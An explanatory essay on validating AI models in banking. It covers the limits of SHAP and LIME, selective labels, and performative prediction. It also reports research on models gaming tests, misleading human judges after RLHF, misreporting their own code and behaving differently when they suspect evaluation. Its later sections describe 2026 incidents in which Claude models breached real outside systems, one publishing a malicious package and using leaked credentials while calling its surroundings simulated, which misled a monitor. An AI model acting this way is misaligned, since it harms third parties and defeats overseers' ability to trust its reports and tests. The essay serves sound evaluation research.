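Bankers tend to call any model they cannot assess a black box, a term that covers three different problems. The first is opacity, where nobody can read the mechanism. The developers have every weight in a file and still can't say which of them made the memo cautious about the company's debt. The second is secrecy, where a vendor could tell the reviewer more but chooses not to. The third is a lack of expertise, where the reviewer can read the mechanism or the argument but cannot judge it.

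Secrecy about third-party models is common. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by two British regulators in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The paper, published by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, compares how countries handle such models. Japan's supervisors accept validation based on the best available information. The United Arab Emirates' central bank is stricter and says banks must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

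Vendors may also keep changes to a model secret. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for controlling AI agents in banks, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out that vendors update their models on their own schedule. A bank may validate a model one day and run different weights the next without having changed anything itself.

A law or a tougher contract could end the secrecy but not the opacity, since even language models whose weights anyone can download are hard to read. To understand them, reviewers depend on research into what happens inside the network. Even if both problems were solved, reviewers would still lack expertise. Suppose the memo's argument is that the company's long leases make its debt riskier than it appears in the accounts. Every step is in plain English, but a reviewer who does not know lease accounting cannot tell a real insight from a confidently stated mistake.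 Similarly, anyone could read the genetic models that predicted eye pressure, but only someone who knew the biology could have judged them.

Two Dutch authorities have already warned about this problem, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. The rules for banks that calculate capital with their own credit models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but an AI model can give an estimate that seems odd to everyone and is still more accurate than a traditional model's. A reviewer who rejects every odd result loses much of what the model adds, and accepting them all would mean not reviewing the model. She therefore has to judge which odd results are correct, but if she could do that, she would hardly need the model.

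### How SHAP and LIME explain a prediction

Banks usually respond to an opaque model by explaining it after the fact. The best-known technique, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides a prediction among the model's inputs, using a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among the players.

The analyst begins by deciding what it means for an input to be missing, because most models cannot run with a blank. A common choice is to substitute a fixed baseline value, such as zero or the average. Let v(S) be the model's output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and the rest have the baseline values. With d inputs in all, the share that goes to input i is

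φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of inputs in S and the sum covers every S that leaves out i. In words, the analyst reveals the real inputs one at a time, notes how far the output moves when input i appears, and averages this over every possible order. The shares always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the baseline prediction.

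Two small models illustrate what this leaves out. Let x₁ be 1 if a customer has recently missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if her card is at its limit and 0 otherwise. Model A assigns x₁ + x₂ points of risk. Model B assigns 2·x₁·x₂ points, so it adds risk only when both conditions are true. The customer in this example has missed a payment and reached her limit, so her inputs are (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0).

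| Real inputs revealed | Model A: x₁ + x₂ | Model B: 2·x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. In model A, revealing x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and revealing it second raises it from 1 to 2, so its share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. In model B, revealing x₁ first changes nothing, and revealing it second raises the output from 0 to 2, so its share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. In both models, x₂'s share is also 1. Both therefore have the attributions (1,1), and a reviewer would see no difference between their charts. But if the customer pays down her card, so that x₂ falls to 0, model A gives her 1 point and model B gives her none.

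SHAP has correctly divided one prediction among the inputs, but it isn't designed to show what would happen to a different customer. A reviewer who suspected an interaction could run SHAP on a second customer at (1,0) and would get attributions of (1,0) for model A and (0,0) for model B. She can try every combination when there are two inputs, but 20 yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations.

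The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the analyst takes (1,0) as the baseline, model B's attributions for the original customer become (0,2), so all of the attribution moves to the card. Neither answer is wrong, because each compares her with a different person. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the method that differ only in how they fill in the missing inputs. One version draws the substitutes from customers who resemble the one in question, so its attributions partly reflect which facts go together in the data, as well as what the model does with them.

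In LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, the analyst instead makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The simple model, called a local surrogate, stands in for the complex one near that input. If the two inputs above could vary smoothly, the surrogate near (1,1) would be x₁ + x₂ for model A and about 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 for model B. LIME would therefore distinguish the two models, although model B's surrogate would give −2 at (0,0), where model B's actual output is 0.

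Words cannot be changed by small amounts, so the analyst deletes them instead. If x₁ and x₂ stand for two words that are either present or absent, and all four combinations count equally, the best straight-line fit has slopes of 1 and 1 for both models. Only the constant differs, and people rarely look at it. Having the same slopes for both models is a problem for text because words depend so heavily on each other. In "the company has not missed a payment", the effect of "not" depends entirely on "missed". Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that SHAP and LIME can still run on text, but they require a lot of computation and take individual words or pieces of words as inputs. Even with an accurate score for each of 5,000 words, the reviewer of a credit memo would not know whether its reasoning about debt holds up.

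### Do explanations help people find faults?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped reviewers notice that something was wrong. Researchers have tested this several times, and the results are mostly discouraging.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of flats in Manhattan. Most had help from a model, simple enough to print on the screen, that weighed either two or eight facts about each flat. Some could see the weights, while others saw only the predictions, which were the same for everyone. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. On ordinary flats, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its weights.

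The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it set the price too high. Participants who could see that weight had what they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the model's price than those who could not see it. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. The researchers suspected information overload, and in a later experiment the gap nearly disappeared when they added a note saying the flat was unusual. In another experiment, participants who first wrote down their own estimate were better at correcting a transparent model's mistakes. A bank could easily copy that practice if its reviewers can produce an estimate worth comparing with the model's.

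These were laypeople, and their model was transparent and open to inspection. Trained staff can also do poorly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a data set, a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, and a tool for explaining it. Some used SHAP, and others used a model that is readable by design, with one curve for each input. The researchers had planted six common problems in the exercise, and participants noticed about 2.5 of them on average. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, but only one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing.

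In the most telling problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at exactly that age. The jump was plain on the charts, and four participants questioned it. One of the others said that 38 seemed to have the strongest effect and was not sure why, but concluded that it "makes sense". Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

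Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. For about half of them, the researchers scrambled the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others but were about as willing to deploy it. Under 6 per cent could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction measured. Neither part of the study had a group without explanations, so it cannot show that the tools made anyone worse at judging models. Experience does seem to help, since people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

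Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied something closer to a validator's task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image models to rely on cues that should not matter, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and tested whether explanations would expose the fault. They also had 200 people look at models that identify dog breeds and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each for use. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw one of three kinds: a map of the pixels that mattered, a list of the most influential training pictures, or a score for how much the model relied on a concept such as stripes. Only some participants were told in advance about the possible false cues.

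Without the warning, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw any of the three kinds. So the explanations made people warier but did not lead them to reject the model. With the warning, the median fell to 2 among those who saw concept scores and stayed at 3 for the other two kinds. But someone has to choose which concepts to score, so concept scores work only for a reviewer who already suspects the actual fault.

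The pixel maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the maps matched a perfect map of the tag, on a scale where 1 is identical. On hand X-rays, the four methods tested scored 0.65 to 0.81 for a model that relied on the tag, and 0.46 to 0.61 for a model that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply, and argues that some methods may reveal unknown false cues. It tests whether explanations of sound and faulty models differ measurably. A reviewer needs such a difference to detect a fault, but the test does not show that she would notice it or have a sound model to compare with.

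The most recent experiment had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, had them carry out 3,735 case reviews. In each, the participant decided whether a case was risky using a model's score and either one of the eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. The estimated effects on the odds of a correct decision ranged from a 24 per cent decrease to a 19 per cent increase, and each was compatible with no effect, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. Three of the versions raised the odds of a more confident answer by roughly half. Misleading scores from the model did reduce accuracy, and those are the cases where an explanation should help.

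No one in these experiments had the weeks of time, the access to developers, or the duty to record objections that a validator has, so a good validation team would probably catch more. But the models were far simpler than a language model, and an ordinary person could understand most of the faults once someone had pointed them out. A reviewer who does not know the subject would not have that advantage.

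### Why existing guidance is hard to meet

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation techniques. An explanation may misrepresent how the model reached its output. A small change to the input can produce a drastically different explanation. An explanation that holds for the cases studied may fail in a wider population. There is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. Finally, a misleading explanation can look plausible, as the data scientists with the scrambled charts found.

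For a validator, the most serious problem with explanation techniques is probably the lack of a standard for judging whether an explanation is correct. An explanation technique is itself a kind of model, with assumptions that can fail, and a bank would normally validate it by comparing its outputs with the truth. The bank can check a predicted default against whether the borrower eventually defaults, but no later event confirms that late payments contributed 40 per cent of a score.

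This weakness also lets developers mislead reviewers. Heo, Joo and Moon describe a developer who discovers that a model for predicting income is biased (*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, 2019). Instead of fixing the bias, the developer trains the model a little further so that explanations no longer reveal it, with almost no loss of accuracy. They found that leading explanation methods of the time were vulnerable to this. A regulator who receives only the altered model has nothing to compare it with. Secrecy and opacity reinforce each other here, because access to the original model or the training data would have exposed the trick.

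Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also examined six guidance documents from five countries to see how AI models would fare under them. Few mention explainability, but most assume that models have it. Supervisors expect directors to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers to document its theory and logic, validators to judge its conceptual soundness, and staff who use it to question its assumptions when results look strange. None of them can do these jobs properly if no one can explain how the model reaches its results.

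Banks' risk ratings make this problem worse. Banks must review a model more often and more intensively the higher they rate its risk. Complexity and important uses both raise the rating, so an opaque model in an important role requires the most thorough examination of its reasoning, even though that reasoning is the hardest to examine. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this effect "somewhat ironic" and propose limited waivers with safeguards. The American agencies' 2026 guidance has removed the requirement for generative AI such as the memo-writing model, but this doesn't make the model's reasoning any easier to examine.

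### Testing without access to the mechanism

A bank could argue that it can test a model without seeing inside it. SR 11-7 advised this for models whose vendors kept the code secret, and the argument is a good one. In the example of the two risk models, sensitivity analysis reveals a difference that SHAP did not. When x₂ is set to 0, the two models return 1 and 0. The method works equally well on secret and opaque models, and it measures the model's actual response instead of an approximation to it.

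One kind of sensitivity test works even when the model knows more than the tester. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest altering the input in ways that preserve its meaning, by swapping in synonyms, adding spelling mistakes or changing the order of the source documents. The meaning of the output should not change. If the answer in a credit memo changes with the order of the attachments, the reviewer can see that something is wrong without knowing how much debt the company can carry.

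A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass a test that only checks whether its answer stays the same when a document is reworded. The tester also has to know which changes preserve the meaning. She might replace "senior debt" with "older debt", thinking the two are synonyms, when in finance senior debt is the debt that a company must repay first. There are also too many possible tests to run them all. If 100 words in a document each have one acceptable synonym, there are 2¹⁰⁰ versions of it, or more than 10³⁰. The reviewer must choose a few of them, and to choose well she needs some idea of where the model is likely to go wrong, which a review of its design used to give her.

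Benchmarking depends more directly on the expertise that reviewers lack. If the bank compares the language model with a simpler method, the two will give different results in some cases. When the language model is better, many of those differences will come from relevant information that the simpler method missed, and others from the language model's errors. The comparison shows the reviewer which memos to examine, but she still has to work out which result is right. Comparing two advanced language models is no easier, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same public text.

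Neither method reveals the reason for a model's answer, and that reason affects how the model behaves when conditions change. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that an AI agent's reasoning can shift while its outputs stay stable, so monitoring the outputs would not detect the shift. Suppose the memo-writing model used to favour retailers with strong cash flow, and after an update by the vendor it favours retailers with famous names. As long as the famous retailers also have strong cash flow, the recommendations stay the same. A reviewer could discover the change by swapping the names on a few sets of accounts, but she would have to think of that test first.

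## When do measured outcomes stop being reliable evidence?

Outcome monitoring avoids most of the difficulties that reviewers of the memo-writing model face. But a record of outcomes is good evidence only if the validator can see the outcomes, someone scores them correctly, and the model behaves in use as it did in testing. Validators of language models have to worry about all three conditions. Banks have always had trouble with missing outcomes, but they had less reason to worry about scoring or behaviour, because a default is easy to recognise and a scorecard gives an applicant the same score whether or not an examiner is watching.

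### Applicants the bank turned down

Banks use reject inference because they have no repayment records for the applicants they turned down. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whether an outcome is recorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017 and describes a much older version in medicine. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, so a hospital's records may contain little evidence about the cases that a diagnostic model misses among other patients.

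Suppose 1,000 people apply for a credit card, a model approves 700 of them, and 21 of the 700 default. The default rate among approved applicants is 3 per cent. If r is the share of the other 300 who would have defaulted, the rate among all applicants is

(21 + 300r) / 1,000

The bank's records are consistent with any value of r between 0 and 1, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.1 to 32.1 per cent. Having ten times as many applicants would not narrow the range, because its width equals the share of applicants the bank turned down.

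The missing errors are also all wrongful rejections. If the model approves a bad borrower, the bank finds out within a couple of years, but it never finds out that the model rejected a good one. A model could therefore have an excellent record while turning away thousands of reliable customers because they had recently moved house. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants. The memo-writing model has the same problem, because when it advises against a loan and the committee agrees, the bank never learns whether the company would have repaid.

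Retraining on the approved applicants can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a lender approves only one kind of applicant, so it sees outcomes only for that kind. The resulting model can be arbitrarily far from the one the lender would have reached with everyone's outcomes.

Statisticians often correct for a lopsided sample by giving some people in it more weight. If the bank approves a quarter of the applicants with low incomes and long job histories, the analyst counts each approved applicant four times, to represent the three-quarters it rejected as well. The weight is 1/P, where P is the chance of approval for that kind of applicant. But if the bank never approves a certain kind, P is zero and the sample contains nobody to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective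 labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew.

One proposal is to fill some of the gaps in measured outcomes with expert judgment where experts consistently agree. This is reasonable when the experts are better than the model. When the model is better, this method counts its answers as errors in the cases where it is right and the experts are wrong.

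*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) takes a less demanding approach, using disagreement between decision-makers. For example, a bank might randomly assign 1,000 applicants to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 12 default, and the lenient one approves 750, of whom 24 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 150 extra borrowers account for 12 extra defaults, a rate of 8 per cent. The bank has learned something about people the strict officer rejects, but still knows nothing about the 250 whom neither would approve. It could estimate their default rate by lending to a random sample of them, if it could bear the cost.

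### Forecasts that change what happens

Even a complete record can mislead if the forecasts helped to produce the outcomes, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change people's behaviour and so invalidate itself. A forecast of heavy traffic can prove wrong because drivers avoid the road, while other forecasts help to bring about the outcomes they predict.

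Lending offers an example of the second sort. Banks charge riskier borrowers more interest, and higher payments make default more likely. Suppose that when the model forecasts a default rate of p for a group of borrowers, the interest the bank then charges leads to an actual rate of

g(p) = 0.02 + 0.5p

A forecast of 10 per cent produces a default rate of 7 per cent. The bank retrains the model on that result and forecasts 7 per cent, which produces 5.5 per cent, and so on until the forecast settles at 4 per cent, where it matches the outcome. The model now passes every back-test. But half of those defaults come from the interest rate the forecast led the bank to charge, since a forecast of zero would have produced a default rate of 2 per cent.

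In the 1950s three scholars, including the economist Franco Modigliani, replied to Morgenstern that there must be a forecast that matches the outcome it leads to, provided that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. If the forecast is a probability, a forecast of 0 cannot be higher than the actual rate and a forecast of 1 cannot be lower, so the two must be equal at some value from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that forecasters can always find such predictions efficiently, even under strict standards of accuracy, but that the predictions are not always desirable. For instance, two opposite forecasts about a bank could both be fully accurate. If a respected forecaster announces that the bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring it down, but if the same forecaster announces that it is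 sound, it may survive.

A helpful response to a forecast can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model gives a group of cardholders a 20 per cent chance of default, the bank phones them to arrange easier payments, and only 8 per cent default. Either the model was wrong or the calls worked, and the bank cannot tell which from these figures. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that outcomes can be observed only under the decision actually taken. The bank could test the effect of the calls by not phoning a small random sample of the group, but someone there would first have to suspect that the calls matter. Outcome monitoring therefore requires some understanding of borrowers, even though it requires no understanding of the model.

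### Scores from events and scores from people

Some tasks can be scored by observing what happens, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or a program compiles. The quality of a strategy memo or a research plan may not become clear for years, if ever, so a person reads the document and grades it. Many tasks fall in between. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so someone has to write tests for it, and a model may cheat to pass them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses an automatic monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

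Evaluators can therefore be much surer about some abilities than others. In November METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier model, on verifiable tasks. The main evidence was information from Anthropic and a task based on training a small language model quickly, which evaluators can score by timing it. METR was less certain whether the new model could fully automate AI research, though it thought this unlikely. After giving the earlier Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, METR reported that the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. The evaluators had to know what a better choice would have been to notice this.

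Specialists can still find faults of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which experts graded scientific reports that teams wrote with Mythos 5.2's help. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders' complaints included exaggerated claims of novelty and citations only shallowly relevant to the problem. A grader without knowledge of the field might well have accepted both and given a higher score.

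### Training on approval

Human ratings become less reliable as evidence when developers also use them to train the model, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people sometimes rate a convincing wrong answer above a correct one, the model may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect. Earlier researchers had told models to deceive people or had trained them on deliberately flawed rewards, but this team used standard methods and did not ask for deception. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. The researchers knew the correct answers, but the human judges did not, and had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

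After the training, judges approved more of the models' answers, although the models had not improved at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' tests.

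Arithmetic shows how badly this can mislead a validator. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that judges approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that judges approve 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60 per cent. If training raises f by 24 points and changes nothing else, approval climbs to 72 per cent. A validator who knows the old error rates might try to correct for them by rearranging the formula:

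a = (approval − f) / (t − f)

With the old f of 40 per cent, she gets (0.72 − 0.40) / (0.80 − 0.40), or 80 per cent. She would report a large improvement in a model that is still right only half the time. To measure the new f she needs questions with known answers, which are hard to find when the model exceeds the expertise of anyone she can ask. AI assistance might help the judges, but that would need testing too.

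The experiment used models far weaker than today's, and judges with more time would have caught more errors. For newer models the evidence is more anecdotal. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards that Anthropic sells to the general public. Automatic graders marked some of the model's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's account of those solutions, peralice suspected that the graders had a bug. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, in ways that changed what the solutions were doing. A sceptical reader could check the model's account against the code, but someone reading a model's credit memo may have nothing so definite to check it against.

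### Can models recognise a test?

Unlike a scorecard, a language model can often distinguish a test from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues published an early systematic measurement of it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test.

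The researchers scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability of being a test than it gives a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Models also did far better than chance at identifying what a test was for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings about Claude Sonnet 3.7, which could often identify the precise purpose of tests of its alignment, meaning whether it follows its developers' intentions.

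Asking a model to spot tests measures its ability to do so, but not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined both in four models. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in each of six models.

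The newest models often appear to suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity go through transcripts of its behavioural audits, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases in the British government's tests.

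Anthropic's 43 per cent and UK AISI's 96 per cent measure different things. Considering that a situation might be a test is a much weaker condition than letting that thought shape a decision. A model that suspects a test almost every time may not be good at recognising tests, because it might be just as suspicious of real users.

### Do they act differently when they recognise one?

Recognition makes a test misleading only if it also changes what the model does. Let s be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and let m₁ and m₀ be its rates of misbehaviour with and without that suspicion. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₀. If suspicion has the same effect everywhere, the rate in use exceeds the rate under test by

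(s under test − s in use) × (m₀ − m₁)

Suppose a model classifies 90 per cent of tests and 10 per cent of real tasks as likely tests, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it classifies this way and 5 per cent of the others. It will misbehave in 1.4 per cent of tests and 4.6 per cent of real tasks, so testing will underestimate the real rate by a factor of more than three. The two rates will be equal if the model classifies the same share of tests and real tasks as likely tests, or if it behaves the same way regardless of the classification. UK AISI's 96 per cent figure provides only one of the four numbers this calculation needs.

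There is some evidence that m₀ and m₁ differ. In a test by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34 per cent of its attempts at a task. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days. The figures come from one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that it would be revealing. An explicit announcement is also different from a suspicion that the model forms by itself, and the model may have read the line as a hint to behave. But Fable 5.2 did take improper shortcuts on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, which suggests that its near-perfect record on many of the purpose-built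 tests flattered it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had found signs of the same effect a year earlier. Marius Hobbhahn reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Such experiments are better evidence than comparing transcripts in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't, because the tests that raise suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways.

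Recognition does not always have this effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that recognition and behaviour vary independently in open models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The judge's scores connect awareness to particular choices, but a model could respond to a suspected test by being either more or less careful.

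Without that estimate, evaluators can find good results hard to interpret. Ivanov's page on the forum LessWrong includes a report that Apollo cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests might look harmless under evaluation and act differently in use. A clean test result is poor evidence against this possibility, because such a model could also produce one.

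### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

In the summer of 2026, Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which they gained access to outside computer systems without permission. In each case, the model was doing a cybersecurity exercise and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

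In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In its first account, in July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, the company thought it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

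Anthropic's researchers changed their minds after a series of experiments in which they showed each output Mythos 5 had received during the incident, without any context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but during the task it explained it away or ignored it.

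The researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the system was real. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. It gave up that route entirely only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

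Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. When researchers inserted a notice that access was forbidden, the model's rate of engagement with the site fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining engagement was read-only.

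Mythos 5 used its belief that nothing was real as an excuse to behave worse, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that models behave better when they suspect a test. In the formula, m₁ can be larger than m₀, in which case a test can overstate how badly a model will behave in use. Anthropic met this problem in its simulations of the incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake.

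UK AISI's investigators advise against dismissing the simulated results for that reason. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that nothing is real. They studied a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

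XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether newer models caused harm less often in simulations because they were better trained or because they were aware of being evaluated. Either would lower the rate of harm, so repeating the simulations would not show which is the cause.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also raised the estimated risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

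The incidents had also been on file for some time before anyone noticed them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one incident from January, which staff found only in August. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, far more than people could read, so Anthropic had Claude review them. That review found no other incident of similar severity.

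Transcripts can also mislead a model that reviews them. When Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the monitored model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent when that reasoning was removed.

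## Can interpretability restore the review of design?

A model can pass any number of behavioural tests by behaving well whenever it detects that it is being tested. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised this problem in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), before there was much evidence of it. Detecting deception in a model could be harder than preventing it, because a capable model may try to evade detection. Hubinger therefore proposed that evaluators test how well developers understand their model, as well as how the model behaves.

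Hubinger was less worried about tests of ability, and repeated the point in a follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). If testers train a model on a task, they strengthen whatever gets the task done, so the model can't easily hide its skill. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims scores as well in training as one that really does, so training doesn't discourage the pretence.

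The proposal resembles the evaluation of conceptual soundness. Both require someone to explain why the model should be expected to work, in addition to showing good results. Hubinger also wanted the demands to become stricter as models become more capable, much as banks review models more intensively when they rate them as riskier. But nobody chose what a language model learned, so its developers have to find out after training what sort of model they got and why.

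Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to set such a test. Evaluators could ask developers to predict the model's behaviour in new situations, but developers might do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either one. Evaluators could also ask which parts of the network produce a behaviour and check the answer by scrambling the parts said to play no role, but a developer who claimed that every part mattered would always pass. Hubinger wanted any method of understanding the model to count, but the most direct is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step what a trained network computes.

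### From activations to features

SHAP and LIME relate a model's output to its input. Mechanistic researchers study the steps in between, especially the activations, which are the numbers a network calculates as it processes a particular text. The network's individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated subjects. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

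To separate the concepts again, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. If x is the list of activations at one point in the model, the autoencoder calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets W, b and V so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

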